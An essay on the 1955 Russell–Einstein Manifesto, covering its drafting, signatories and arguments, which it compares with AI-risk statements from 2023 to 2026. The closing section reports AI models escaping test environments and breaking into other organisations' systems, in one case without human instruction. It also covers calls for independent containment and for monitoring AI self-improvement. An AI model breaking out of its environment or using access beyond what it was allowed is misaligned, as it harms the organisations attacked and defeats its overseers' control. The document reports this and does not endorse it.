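# The Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955 as a template for AI-risk statements

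## How the manifesto was written, signed and received

The Russell–Einstein Manifesto is a short statement on nuclear war that the British philosopher Bertrand Russell made public in London on 9 July 1955. It warns that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and it asks governments to settle their disputes peacefully. Ten scientists signed it with Russell, among them Albert Einstein, who died before it appeared. Since 2023, people who warn of the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have cited it as a precedent for AI-risk statements, which are public texts with named signatories that warn of grave harm from advanced AI and usually ask for action. They cite it because its signatories came from both sides of a political divide and spoke about a danger that science had created.

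### The Bikini test and the third stage

The Hiroshima bomb worked by fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear weapon, also uses fusion, the joining of light nuclei. Fusion needs a very high temperature to start, so a fission bomb ignites it. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, with a yield of 15 megatons, a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The explosion threw radioactive particles into the air, and this fallout settled over a wide area. Some of it landed on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and its crew of 23, one of whom later died from the radiation.

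Six weeks after the test, the BBC put on a television programme about the new bomb and asked Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had worked on the wartime Manhattan Project, to explain the physics. Russell was also a guest, and they met there for the first time. Rotblat (1998), in *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement*, recalled that he gave viewers the official account of a two-stage device, in which fission sets off fusion. On that account, the bomb would be "clean" because the blast and heat grow a thousandfold but the radioactivity, which comes mostly from the small fission igniter, hardly grows.

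Some months later Rotblat met Yasushi Nishiwaki, a Japanese scientist who had measured far more radioactivity on the boat than Rotblat had expected. Rotblat gradually concluded that the bomb had a third stage, in which fast neutrons from the fusion stage split layers of uranium-238. This last round of fission would raise the radioactivity by nearly the same factor as the blast and heat.

Rotblat passed his findings to Russell privately. He published them only after the US Atomic Energy Commission issued a statement implying that fallout posed no health hazard, and the British government tried to stop him. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) complained in its February 1955 newsletter that the commission had taken almost a year to confirm the facts about the test. Russell therefore had better information in the winter of 1954 than most of the public he was about to address.

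### From "Man's Peril" to a draft

Russell gave a talk called "Man's Peril" on BBC radio on 23 December 1954. He was 82, and a Nobel Prize in Literature had made him one of the best-known intellectuals in the world. More than six million people listened, according to *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement*, an account from the McMaster University library that holds Russell's papers. The talk ended with an appeal to "remember your humanity, and forget the rest", which became the most quoted line of the manifesto. Yet in the late 1940s Russell had staunchly defended the Cold War policies of Western governments, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*. That record must have made him harder to dismiss as a friend of Moscow.

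The broadcast tentatively suggested that one or more neutral states set up a commission to study the effects of nuclear war, and did not propose a scientists' manifesto. In his autobiography, Russell presents the change of plan as his own idea, which came to him as he weighed the response to the talk. But on 1 February 1955 the German physicist Max Born told the chemist Otto Hahn that he had written to Russell after the broadcast to suggest a public warning by leading scientists, perhaps all of them Nobel laureates, and that Russell had taken up the suggestion. The historian Horst Kant (2002) prints the letter in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*. Others also wanted scientists to act together, and Russell gave the effort momentum and a famous name. Rotblat had for some time been discussing an international conference of scientists with Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the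 *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, but they could do little while Stalin lived and Soviet scientists had almost no contact with the West.

Russell wrote first to Einstein, who liked the plan but was too ill to do much for it and asked him to write the text himself. Russell reworked "Man's Peril" and sent the result to Einstein on 5 April 1955, with a list of people who might sign. *BRACERS Record Detail for 55769*, a catalogue entry from the Bertrand Russell Archives, shows that the text and a list of "suggested signatories" went to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr the same day, so Rotblat was not quite right in remembering that Russell collected other signatures only once he had Einstein's. While he waited, Russell also shared the plan with members of 30 parliaments who were meeting in Rome. The N.Z. Press Association's *Bertrand Russell On World Peace* reported that he told them on 16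 April that the world's most eminent scientists should jointly proclaim that war could not go on.

Two days later he flew from Rome to Paris, and during the flight the pilot announced that Einstein had died. Russell thought the plan had failed, because he expected other scientists to follow Einstein's lead. But at his hotel in Paris he found a short letter that Einstein had signed on 11 April. Einstein wrote that he was "gladly willing to sign your excellent statement" and agreed with the choice of prospective signatories.

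Einstein's letter gave the manifesto its most famous signature and much of its drama. It probably also made the wording hard to change, because Einstein had died and could not approve a new version.

### Who signed and who refused

Russell wanted eminent signatories, preferably Nobel laureates. According to *The Early Days of Pugwash* (Rotblat, 2001), he cared even more that they come from both the political left and the right. The fifteen people he proposed to Einstein came from twelve countries, including the Soviet Union, China and India. Five of them signed: Born, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the British physicist Cecil Powell and the Japanese physicist Hideki Yukawa. Russell then added Rotblat and three Americans: the physicist Percy Bridgman, the geneticist Hermann Muller and the chemist Linus Pauling.

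The signatories were eminent but not very balanced politically. Nine of the eleven had a Nobel Prize, all but Infeld and Rotblat. Infeld was the only signatory from a communist country, and Joliot-Curie was the only declared communist from the West. Nobody from the Soviet Union, China or India signed, and seven of the eleven lived in Britain or the United States.

Rotblat says only that the Soviet, Chinese and Indian scientists did not sign "for various reasons". Russell was still trying to persuade some of them in the last weeks. The Bertrand Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 58847* lists a letter of 22 June to the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltzyn, with others to China and Sweden. Skobeltzyn replied on 1 July, eight days before the launch. It is unclear whether the Soviet authorities held him back or he had too little time to get permission. He is unlikely to have objected to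 associating with the signatories, since two years later he attended the first of the conferences that grew out of the manifesto.

Bohr's refusal is easier to explain, because he had campaigned for more than a decade for what he called an "open world", in which nations would share information fully before they tried to agree on weapons. He also preferred to talk to statesmen in confidence, and in 1944 he had put his case in person to Roosevelt and to Churchill, who afterwards wrote that Bohr ought to be confined. Aaserud argues in *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* that Bohr therefore differed in both method and substance from other scientists who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. He had objected strongly to the Stockholm appeal of 1950 because it called for abolition without requiring openness first, and he turned down Russell's text on the same grounds. He already disliked joint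 public appeals in the 1930s. When the Soviet authorities prevented the physicist Peter Kapitza from returning to Cambridge, Bohr declined to join a collective protest and recommended a personal approach from someone the Russians respected.

Hahn broadly agreed with the text. He had discovered nuclear fission with Fritz Strassmann in 1938, and in February 1955 he had warned on German radio that a war with the new bombs would have no victors. When he read the manifesto in the newspapers, he wrote in his notebook on 12 July that it said roughly what his own group meant to say, but that he had refused Russell because of its "one-sided left tendency". Kant explains that Hahn feared being associated with communists, which could ruin a public cause in 1950s West Germany. Hahn was also president of the Max Planck Society, the country's leading research organisation. Russell wanted a broad range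 of signatories, including Joliot-Curie, and this counted against him with Hahn.

Hahn's own text was the Mainau Declaration, which he released on 15 July 1955 during the annual meeting of Nobel laureates at Lindau on Lake Constance. It too called on nations to renounce force as a last resort. The number of laureates who signed it grew from 18 to 52, according to the Max Planck Society's *Science's appeal against war*.

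Six laureates on Russell's original list did not sign the manifesto: Bohr, Hahn, the British physiologist Edgar Adrian, the physicists Wolfgang Pauli and Manne Siegbahn, and the American chemist Harold Urey. Within a year, all of them except Bohr and Siegbahn had signed the Mainau text, as had every living laureate who had signed the manifesto, including Russell and Joliot-Curie. Most of these men could evidently accept a warning that nuclear war would be a catastrophe for everyone. Their decisions seem to have depended a good deal on who else was signing and who was asking.

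### Three notes at the foot of the page

Joliot-Curie also nearly refused to sign. He headed the World Federation of Scientific Workers, a pro-Soviet body that Russell wanted to keep his distance from, and he asked for changes that Russell would not make. Eric Burhop, a left-wing physicist in Britain, carried messages between them. When that failed, Joliot-Curie sent his deputy, Pierre Biquard, to London to finish the negotiation. Russell later told Rotblat that Burhop was "the bluest of Tories" compared with Biquard.

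They agreed to leave the main text as it was and to put any points on which a signatory differed in notes underneath, with his name attached. Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) prints two notes from Joliot-Curie. Where the manifesto asks whether mankind shall renounce war, he wished to add "as a means of settling differences between States". On a plain reading, this leaves revolutions and civil wars out of the pledge, which would matter to a communist. Where the text says that abolishing war will require distasteful limits on national sovereignty, he wished to add that all must agree to these limits and that they must serve the interests of all. The third note, from Muller, addresses the other side's concerns. Transcend's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto 69 Years Later* records that he took the manifesto's general reduction of armaments to mean "a concomitant balanced reduction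 of all armaments", so that neither side was to disarm first.

These differences were significant, since governments themselves could not agree on sovereignty or the order of disarmament. A redraft that tried to satisfy both a French communist and a cautious American might have taken years or produced a vague text. Hahn's circle had similar doubts about drafting in a group. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who wrote the final version of the Mainau text, told Born in May 1955 that large bodies are in practice unable to compose a well-considered text. He thought discussion at Lindau was fine, provided that the group published essentially what it had brought along.

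### Caxton Hall

Russell planned for the press much more carefully than he had for the signatories. An editor he consulted called in colleagues, who offered to arrange and pay for a press conference if their part was kept secret for a while. They first booked a small room in Caxton Hall, Westminster, because Russell feared that few journalists would come. As word spread, they moved the conference to the building's largest hall, and on Saturday 9 July reporters and broadcasters from many countries filled it. Russell also worried about technical questions on the bomb, so a few days beforehand he had asked Rotblat to chair the conference. Rotblat was in an Irish village at the time, and Russell reached him through the police station, which had the only telephone there.

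A press release summarized the manifesto for reporters in advance. According to the copy in the Festival de Poesía de Medellín's *A statement on nuclear weapons* (1955), it stated that neither side could hope for victory in a nuclear war and that there was a real danger that "dust and rain from radio-active clouds" would exterminate the human race. Russell then read the manifesto aloud and took questions. Some of the reporters were openly hostile at first, but Rotblat thought Russell's answers won the audience over.

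The organisers mistakenly left Born's name off the list of signatories. Most German publications then printed the manifesto without his name, as Kant notes, so their readers did not learn that Born, a German physicist, had signed it.

### Reception

Rotblat describes excellent coverage around the world and hundreds of letters and cables of support from individuals and groups in many countries. He signed the manifesto, chaired its launch and wrote more than forty years later, so his account warrants some caution. But Kant, who had no stake in the matter, also judges that the manifesto made more of an impression than the Mainau Declaration, and gives Russell's better-prepared press campaign as a probable reason. Hahn's group had relied on its text alone to attract attention. In September 1955 the association of German physical societies passed a resolution welcoming both documents with "deep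 satisfaction and full agreement".

McMaster University's history of the manifesto also mentions "sceptical or downright hostile voices", some of them scientists who had declined to sign. They could not imagine the struggle between communism and anti-communism giving way to such an appeal, or did not want it to. Hahn's notebook shows how such a critic could privately agree with nearly all of the manifesto's content and still object to its source.

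At a London conference in August where Russell spoke, a Soviet delegation under Alexander Topchiev pledged the help of all Soviet scientists in a campaign against war, according to a photograph caption in The Press' *Russian Scientists at London Conference* (1955). This was a gain for Russell, since no Soviet scientist had signed the manifesto in July, but it would have looked like further proof to anyone who already considered the manifesto a left-wing enterprise.

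Governments responded much less than the public did. Russell sent the text to heads of state and told the press that he was bringing the warning to the notice of "all the powerful Governments of the world". The leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France met in Geneva later that month, but they had agreed to meet before the manifesto came out. None of the three countries that then had nuclear weapons gave up the hydrogen bomb. In West Germany, where physicists had endorsed both appeals, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer announced in April 1957 that he planned to equip the army with tactical nuclear weapons. In response, 18 scientists, including Hahn and Born, issued a new protest.

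The manifesto also called for scientists to meet, and this call drew the most practical offers. Jawaharlal Nehru, the prime minister of India, was keen to host a conference in New Delhi. Within days of the launch, Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist in Ohio, wrote to Russell offering to pay for one in a Canadian fishing village.

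## The manifesto's argument, premise by premise

When Russell turned "Man's Peril" into the manifesto, he mostly weakened what he had claimed on the radio. In the text that Pugwash publishes, the argument comes down to six premises:

1. The signatories speak "as human beings, members of the species Man", and not for a nation or a bloc.
2. A war with hydrogen bombs "might quite possibly put an end to the human race". This is a claim about what could happen, and Russell adds that no expert calls the worst results certain.
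3. Experts' views on the danger follow their knowledge and not their politics, and "the men who know most are the most gloomy".
4. A ban on the weapons alone "would no longer be considered binding in time of war", because the side that built them would win.
5. Mankind must therefore renounce war itself, at the price of "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty".
6. An agreement to give up nuclear weapons is still welcome, "though only as a first step".

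The closing resolution asks governments for much less than the abolition of war. It urges them to recognize and "acknowledge publicly" that a world war cannot serve their purposes, and therefore to settle all their disputes peacefully. It does not ask them to disarm, sign a treaty, admit inspectors or give up any sovereignty. The historian Jason Dawsey writes in the National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"* that the text "slides quickly into a politics of moderation".

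Russell had given a reason for such modesty in the broadcast, but he cut it from the manifesto. In a passage reproduced in *Man's Peril* (2019), McMaster University's annotated edition of the talk, he compares the two blocs to duellists. Each man fears death and would like to settle, but neither can say so without looking like a coward. In the same way, a government that announced alone that it would never fight would be "diplomatically at the mercy of the other side". If all governments make the same admission together, none has to go first.

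### Speaking for the species

Russell was an awkward spokesman for the whole species, because in the 1940s he had wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war. In October 1945 he proposed a confederation under American leadership. If the Soviet Union refused to join after time to reflect, he wrote, war would be justifiable and "a casus belli would not be difficult to find". The next year the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed atomic energy under international control with no national veto. The Soviet government rejected it, and Russell's tone hardened. In November 1947 he told Einstein that the only hope for peace, a slender one, "lies in frightening Russia". In May 1948 he wrote to Walter Marseille, a psychiatrist in California, that a war would be worthwhile even if it left western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries".

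When a BBC interviewer asked Russell in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war against Soviet Russia, he answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." In *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, the philosopher David Blitz argues that Russell was unfair to himself. In public, Russell had always said that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control, and he hoped the threat would make war unnecessary. Ray Perkins (1994) calls this conditional advocacy of preventive war. In a later reply to Blitz, Perkins essentially agreed and did not much mind which label people used.

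The public record supports Blitz on the condition. But Russell also told Marseille that he did not think the Russians would yield without war, and he admitted in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". For a few years he was willing to accept a nuclear war that he expected the West to win.

This history does not refute the premise, because the signatories asked people to set their loyalties aside and admitted to having their own: "Most of us are not neutral in feeling". The manifesto also gives a reason for Russell's change of mind. It tells readers to stop asking which steps would give their own side military victory, "for there no longer are such steps". In 1948, when only the United States had the bomb, Russell thought such steps existed. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and by the end of 1953 both powers had thermonuclear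 weapons. Russell's autobiography, which Blitz (2000) quotes in *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism*, also cites Stalin's death, the Bikini test and McCarthyism in the United States as reasons, so the change was partly political.

Russell's earlier writing shows that someone who appeals to the interests of all humanity can still favour a very aggressive policy if one side is able to win. He opened the conclusion of a 1947 pamphlet by saying that "mankind cannot long survive" in an age of scientific warfare unless it prevents great wars. A few steps later he concluded that if diplomatic pressure on Russia failed, war was inevitable, and that it would do less damage if it came soon than if it came later.

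### The size of the bomb and the number of dead

On the radio Russell spoke of a bomb 25,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The manifesto has 2,500. Scientists at the time usually put the Hiroshima bomb at about 20,000 tons of TNT, or 20 kilotons, the figure in *The Hydrogen Bomb*, a scientists' description written after the Bikini test. On that basis the sizes compare as follows:

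| Bomb | Yield in megatons | Multiple of Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| Bikini test, March 1954 | 15 | 750 |
| The manifesto's bomb | 50 | 2,500 |
| Largest bomb ever exploded, October 1961 | about 50 | about 2,500 |
| The bomb in Russell's broadcast | 500 | 25,000 |

Later estimates put the Hiroshima bomb's yield nearer 15 kilotons, which makes the Bikini bomb 1,000 times as powerful and reduces the manifesto's bomb to 37.5 megatons. Russell's corrected number was sound on either estimate, and the Soviet Union reached it six years later.

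McMaster University's editors point to the American physicist Ralph Lapp as a likely source for the correction. In May 1954 he had observed that diminishing returns would set in above 50 megatons, or 2,500 Hiroshimas. A bomb's blast radius grows only with the cube root of its yield, so a bomb 2,500 times as powerful wrecks buildings about 14 times as far away, over an area about 180 times as large.

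Fallout does not depend on yield alone either. For the 1961 test, Soviet designers replaced the uranium in the last stage with lead and exploded the bomb high above the ground, so it produced little fallout for its size. Russell was describing a bomb exploded "near the ground or under water", which throws up radioactive dust.

Russell also weakened his claim about extinction between the broadcast and the manifesto. He changed "quite likely" to "might quite possibly", and the last line went from "nothing" but universal death to "the risk of universal death". People tended to hear the stronger version. The Spectator's reviewer, in *Television and Radio* (1954), took the broadcast to mean that radioactive pollution would probably extinguish all life on earth, and Dawsey still takes the manifesto to imply that a nuclear war would sooner or later exterminate everyone.

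Later research suggests that fallout is a smaller threat to human survival than Russell believed. Its radiation drops roughly tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so after two weeks it is about a thousandth of its level at one hour. Many people could survive by sheltering, and the heaviest fallout comes down in plumes downwind of the targets. Fallout from a big war could still kill enormous numbers of people, but in 1975 a US National Academy of Sciences committee that considered a 10,000-megaton war expected the human species to survive.

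Nobody in 1955 mentioned nuclear winter, which turned out to be the more serious threat to the species. In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cool the land. Biologists working with Sagan wrote that they could not exclude human extinction. In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, though a few countries such as Australia might still feed themselves. Researchers still dispute how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, modelled a war between India and Pakistan and found that much less soot would get there than Robock's group had assumed.

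Extinction therefore looks unlikely but hard to rule out, and hunger is a more plausible cause than radiation. Russell's cautious wording fits this assessment better than his picture of mankind dying slowly of radiation. The revision does little to weaken his conclusion, because a war that killed five billion people would give no government what it wanted, whether or not the survivors eventually rebuilt.

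### Which experts Russell asked

Russell claimed that experts' views on the danger did not depend "in any degree upon their politics or prejudices", at least "so far as our researches have revealed". The manifesto names none of these experts, but the broadcast quoted the retired air marshals Sir John Slessor and Sir Philip Joubert, and Lord Adrian, a nerve physiologist who later declined to sign. None of the three was a specialist in fallout. A sheet of quotations in the handwriting of Russell's wife, Edith, also contains a forecast by the nuclear physicist Otto Frisch, which Russell did not use. It said only that many hydrogen bombs might contaminate the atmosphere until it became "harmful to living organisms". Frisch probably knew more about radioactivity than the other three, and his statement was the mildest.

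A collection of published warnings can make experts look gloomier than they are. Suppose that 20 of 100 experts are gloomy, the same share as among the general public. If half of the gloomy experts speak publicly but only a tenth of the other 80 do, the public will hear from 10 gloomy experts and 8 calm ones. Someone who compares those 18 with ordinary people will wrongly conclude that knowledge makes people gloomy. Secrecy would have made the problem worse in 1955, because many of the people who knew most worked on the weapons and could not speak freely. Edward Teller, a leading designer of the American hydrogen bomb, was well informed, and he supported the weapon so strongly that, as Blitz notes, he came into sharp conflict with both Einstein and Russell.

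The claim about politics has better support. Hahn thought the manifesto leaned to the left, yet he had given much the same warning himself. Russell could not have known about the best evidence on his side, an article that Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, drafted with three colleagues in March 1954. It warned that a war with the new weapons could end all life on Earth. The four men knew a great deal and had strong reasons to keep quiet. The Soviet leadership did not let them publish the article.

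Slessor and Joubert accepted Russell's description of the danger but, unlike him, drew hope from the bomb. Russell quoted Slessor as saying that a world war "would be general suicide", but Slessor had also told television viewers that such weapons were a reason for "real hope and encouragement". Joubert thought the hydrogen bomb "may give us peace today".

### Bans, deterrence and the abolition of war

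Russell already distrusted bans a month after Hiroshima, when he wrote to a friend that agreements not to use the atomic bomb were pointless, "as they would not be kept". The manifesto argues that once a war has started, each side must fear that the other is building hydrogen bombs, and that a side that holds back will lose to one that does not. Both sides will therefore build them, whatever they promised in peacetime.

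Poison gas is an obvious test of this. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use in war, and in the Second World War Britain and Germany both held large stocks but did not use gas against each other in battle. In 1936 Russell had expected bombs and gas to devastate cities within days of the outbreak of war, and Blitz records that he later admitted overestimating the destruction. Fear of retaliation probably did more than the treaty to prevent gas warfare, and gas was unlikely to win the war for anyone. The example therefore supports Russell's low opinion of promises not to use a weapon, but it counts against the resolution's flat statement that in any future world war nuclear weapons "will certainly be employed".

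The same example suggests an alternative to Russell's choice between ending the human race and renouncing war. Governments might keep the weapons and go on fighting smaller wars, but avoid a world war because they fear one. Churchill had told Parliament in March 1955 that safety might become "the sturdy child of terror". Russell had relied on the same idea in 1948, when he wanted the West to "make the Russians afraid of war". It was less obvious then that leaders would hold back from using nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower had said publicly that they should be used "just exactly as you would use a bullet", as quoted in History News Network's *Einstein, Russell, and the Bomb*. Yet 71 years after the manifesto, countries still fight wars, and none has used a nuclear weapon in one since 1945. Wars in Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Ukraine have involved nuclear powers without becoming a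 world war. This is strong evidence that Russell left out a real possibility.

The absence of nuclear war since 1955 is weak evidence that deterrence will keep working. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges around a Soviet submarine whose crew had lost contact with Moscow. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as the launch of five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. A defender of deterrence can fairly reply that fear of the consequences gave both men a reason to hesitate. But another officer in either position might have acted differently, and a single such decision could have started a nuclear war.

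The record is also short. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding one for 71 years would be about 49 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, it would be 24 per cent. The absence of nuclear war so far therefore makes a very high annual risk implausible, but it is consistent with a risk of 1 per cent, which would bring a 63 per cent chance of war over the next century. Russell's choice would be more accurately described as one between renouncing war and accepting a risk of nuclear war that accumulates over time.

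Russell said very little in the manifesto about what renouncing war would involve. In 1947 he had wanted a single world government with a monopoly of the major weapons, but the manifesto mentions only limits on sovereignty. Einstein had explained to him at the time that even the more modest Baruch Plan was hard for the Soviet Union to accept, because the Soviets had to meet its demands at once while the United States could choose when to hand over its bombs. To describe the necessary institution, Russell would have had to settle such questions, and he would probably have lost signatures on one side or the other.

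### The first step

The manifesto welcomes a weapons agreement, which Russell had not done in the broadcast, where he went straight from the failure of bans to the duellists. The manifesto calls trust in a ban "illusory" but still recommends one, because a ban could help before a war even though it would not hold once war had begun. It could reduce tension and the fear of a surprise attack, and so make war less likely.

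Russell attached a condition: each side must believe that the other has carried out the agreement "sincerely". Atomic scientists had identified this difficulty in the Franck Report of June 1945, arguing that "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" could prevent an effective agreement. The Stimson Center's *The Russel-Einstein Manifesto* (2019) opens its account with that sentence. In 1947 Russell had told Einstein that inspection was essential, but the manifesto does not mention it. This part of the argument has aged well. Without abolishing war, governments have since negotiated agreements with inspection, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000.

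### Humanity and self-interest

"Remember your humanity, and forget the rest" is a moral appeal to care about everyone and put one's own side second. Most of the text appeals instead to each side's self-interest, arguing that a war would be "disastrous to all parties" and that readers "and their children and their grandchildren" are in danger. Russell had named both motives in his earlier broadcast when he asked whether mankind was incapable of "impartial love" and blind even to its own "self-preservation", but he left that sentence out of the manifesto.

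The manifesto's conclusion depends on the argument from shared interest. A government that cares only about its own citizens can accept the whole resolution, because it only has to see that a world war would defeat its own purposes. The moral appeal could not support the resolution alone. Russell was already thinking about the survival of mankind in 1947, yet he wanted to threaten Russia. He changed his policy largely because he no longer believed that either side could win. However, a government acting from self-interest may not want to abolish war altogether, because it may still expect to gain from a small war or a well-judged threat.

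The argument needs the moral appeal to explain why extinction would be worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. Russell (1961) returned to this point in *Has Man a Future?*, where he imagines pleading for the species before Osiris, the Egyptian judge of the dead. He concedes that most people since the invention of agriculture have lived in hardship, but asks for more time because of what human beings might still achieve. A government weighing its own interests over the next few decades has little reason to count the loss of those achievements.

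## What AI-risk statements share with the manifesto and where they differ

Some AI-risk statements quote the manifesto, and others resemble it without mentioning it. Sometimes only a commentator makes the connection, usually because famous scientists have signed a warning about their own field. Neither a quotation nor a commentator's comparison establishes that a statement works as the manifesto did. That depends on whether the signatories are known for their knowledge and come from rival sides, whether the danger threatens everyone, and whether the text admits uncertainty, makes a specific request and names a next step. The manifesto had all of these features to some degree, though it represented rival sides only weakly.

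### The Rome Declaration

The Rome Declaration of 16 July 2026, which came out of a three-day assembly on AI and nuclear war, ends by crediting Russell and Einstein with the appeal to "remember your humanity, and forget the rest". According to Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026), International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War and an existing assembly of Nobel laureates initiated the meeting. The Pugwash Conferences, which grew out of the manifesto, were an organising partner, according to Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*. The Vatican hosted the first two days at Castel Gandolfo, two months after Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical on AI.

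More than 200 people attended the assembly. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) lists laureates in peace, medicine, economics and physics, religious leaders, nuclear weapons researchers, and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paoline's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly* reports that thirty laureates took part, and *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) reports that over a dozen of them signed the declaration in Rome on the last day, as did other experts. *Humanity at the Threshold* (The Elders, 2026) identifies two signatories, the former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos and the Congolese surgeon Denis Mukwege, both winners of the Nobel Peace Prize. The published declaration lists no names, so it is hard to tell whether the experts from AI companies signed, although their companies would have to carry out much of what it asks.

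The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) says that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch nuclear weapons. It calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. This is probably its easiest request, because the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that AI should never decide on the use of nuclear weapons, as the campaign *Global Call for AI Red Lines* points out. But a human making the final decision may still have only minutes and depend on evidence from a machine. The Soviet warning system that raised the false alarm in 1983 had no power to launch anything. The declaration partly addresses this problem by also asking states to extend decision time and give up launch-on-warning.

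The declaration's request on self-improvement concerns AI systems that develop better successors without human researchers. It asks that no organisation start this process, and no government permit it, unless people can monitor and halt it. A company that trusted its own monitoring could go ahead, and the declaration does not name anyone who would check.

The declaration also asks governments, companies and international organisations to "enable coordinated slowdown" of the most advanced AI development through shared verification and evaluations. It asks them to build the means to slow development, but sets no date or capability level for using those means.

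The declaration borrows the manifesto's ending but not its main argument, because it calls for the verified elimination of nuclear weapons within an agreed period without asking anyone to renounce war. It is also less careful about uncertainty. It states that "our survival" is at stake but gives no estimate of the risk, and it does not explain how AI might end human life except through its effect on nuclear weapons. The declaration makes more than twenty requests, compared with Russell's single modest one. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, quoted by Clarke, called it "a useful starting point" whose practical value would depend on what governments and developers did next.

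### Five other statements

Most AI-risk statements do not mention the manifesto, but many share some of its features. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence from May 2023, is now mainly of historical interest. In September 2025 the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) at the United Nations. Red lines are AI behaviours or uses that the signatories want forbidden. In October the Future of Life Institute, a US think tank, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, about AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. The institute published a broader text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, in 2026. On 13 October 2026 scientists released an open letter about AI models that had escaped from their test environments. Reuters covered the letter in *Around 400 researchers call for international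 body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

| Statement | Signatories | Danger described | Main request | Deadline or next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk, 2023 | Hundreds of scientists, executives and public figures | Extinction | Make the risk a global priority | None |
| AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Over 300 people, over 90 organisations | Engineered pandemics, mass unemployment, loss of control and others | International agreement on red lines, with enforcement | Agreement by the end of 2026 |
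| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | About 134,000 people | Harms from lost livelihoods to extinction | Prohibition on developing superintelligence | None, but two conditions for lifting it |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | About 40 organisations, over 100 people | Replacement of humans, concentrated power | 33 principles | None |
| Containment letter, October 2026 | About 400 scientists from 34 countries | Cyberattacks by escaped AI models | International body for standards and incident reports | Isolate such models from networks at once |

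The superintelligence statement has gained signatures quickly. It had 32,214 when *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* appeared. The statement's own page has shown 71,390, and the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters gives 134,015, which seems to be a later figure. That many signatures is evidence of public support, but it adds little to the statement's authority as a scientific warning, which rests on signatories such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI.

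The 2023 sentence crossed political lines better than Russell's manifesto did. Its signatories include Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Albert Efimov of the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence, whereas nobody from the Soviet Union or China signed the manifesto. Zhang, Zeng and the computer scientist Andrew Yao support the red lines call, as does Z.ai, a Chinese company that builds AI models. Russell had to deal with political differences between signatories in footnotes, but both AI texts avoid the questions on which Chinese and American signatories might disagree. The 2023 sentence proposes no policy, and the organisers of the red lines call state that it endorses no particular red line.

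The short AI statements most resemble the manifesto in what they try to achieve. The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute both write that they want to create "common knowledge", meaning that people hold a view, know that others hold it, and know that the others know this too. Russell's duellists needed the same thing, since neither could admit wanting to settle unless both did. But the manifesto asked governments to make the admission, whereas the AI statements mostly show what scientists and the public think, which a government can know without committing itself to anything.

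The superintelligence statement and the October letter treat uncertainty differently. The superintelligence statement calls for a prohibition that would stay until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe, and strong public support. The burden of proof therefore falls on the builders, and the statement's supporters do not have to prove that superintelligence would be disastrous. The October letter makes a flat prediction. BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) quotes its warning that without immediate changes such incidents "will continue to occur" and that future ones "will be far more damaging".

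That letter also makes the most practical request. During 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and in OpenAI's case no human had told the agents to do it. The scientists want developers to cut such models off from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They also want an international body to record every failure of containment and eventually publish the records (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Canada's AI minister had already suggested a similar body, but the European Union's technology chief had said a few days earlier that its existing AI law was enough to deal with rogue systems.

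The red lines call is the only one of the five that set governments a deadline, and by early December 2026 less than a month remained. The campaign reports six workshops and contacts with diplomats from over twenty countries, but no treaty negotiations.

### Do those who know most worry most?

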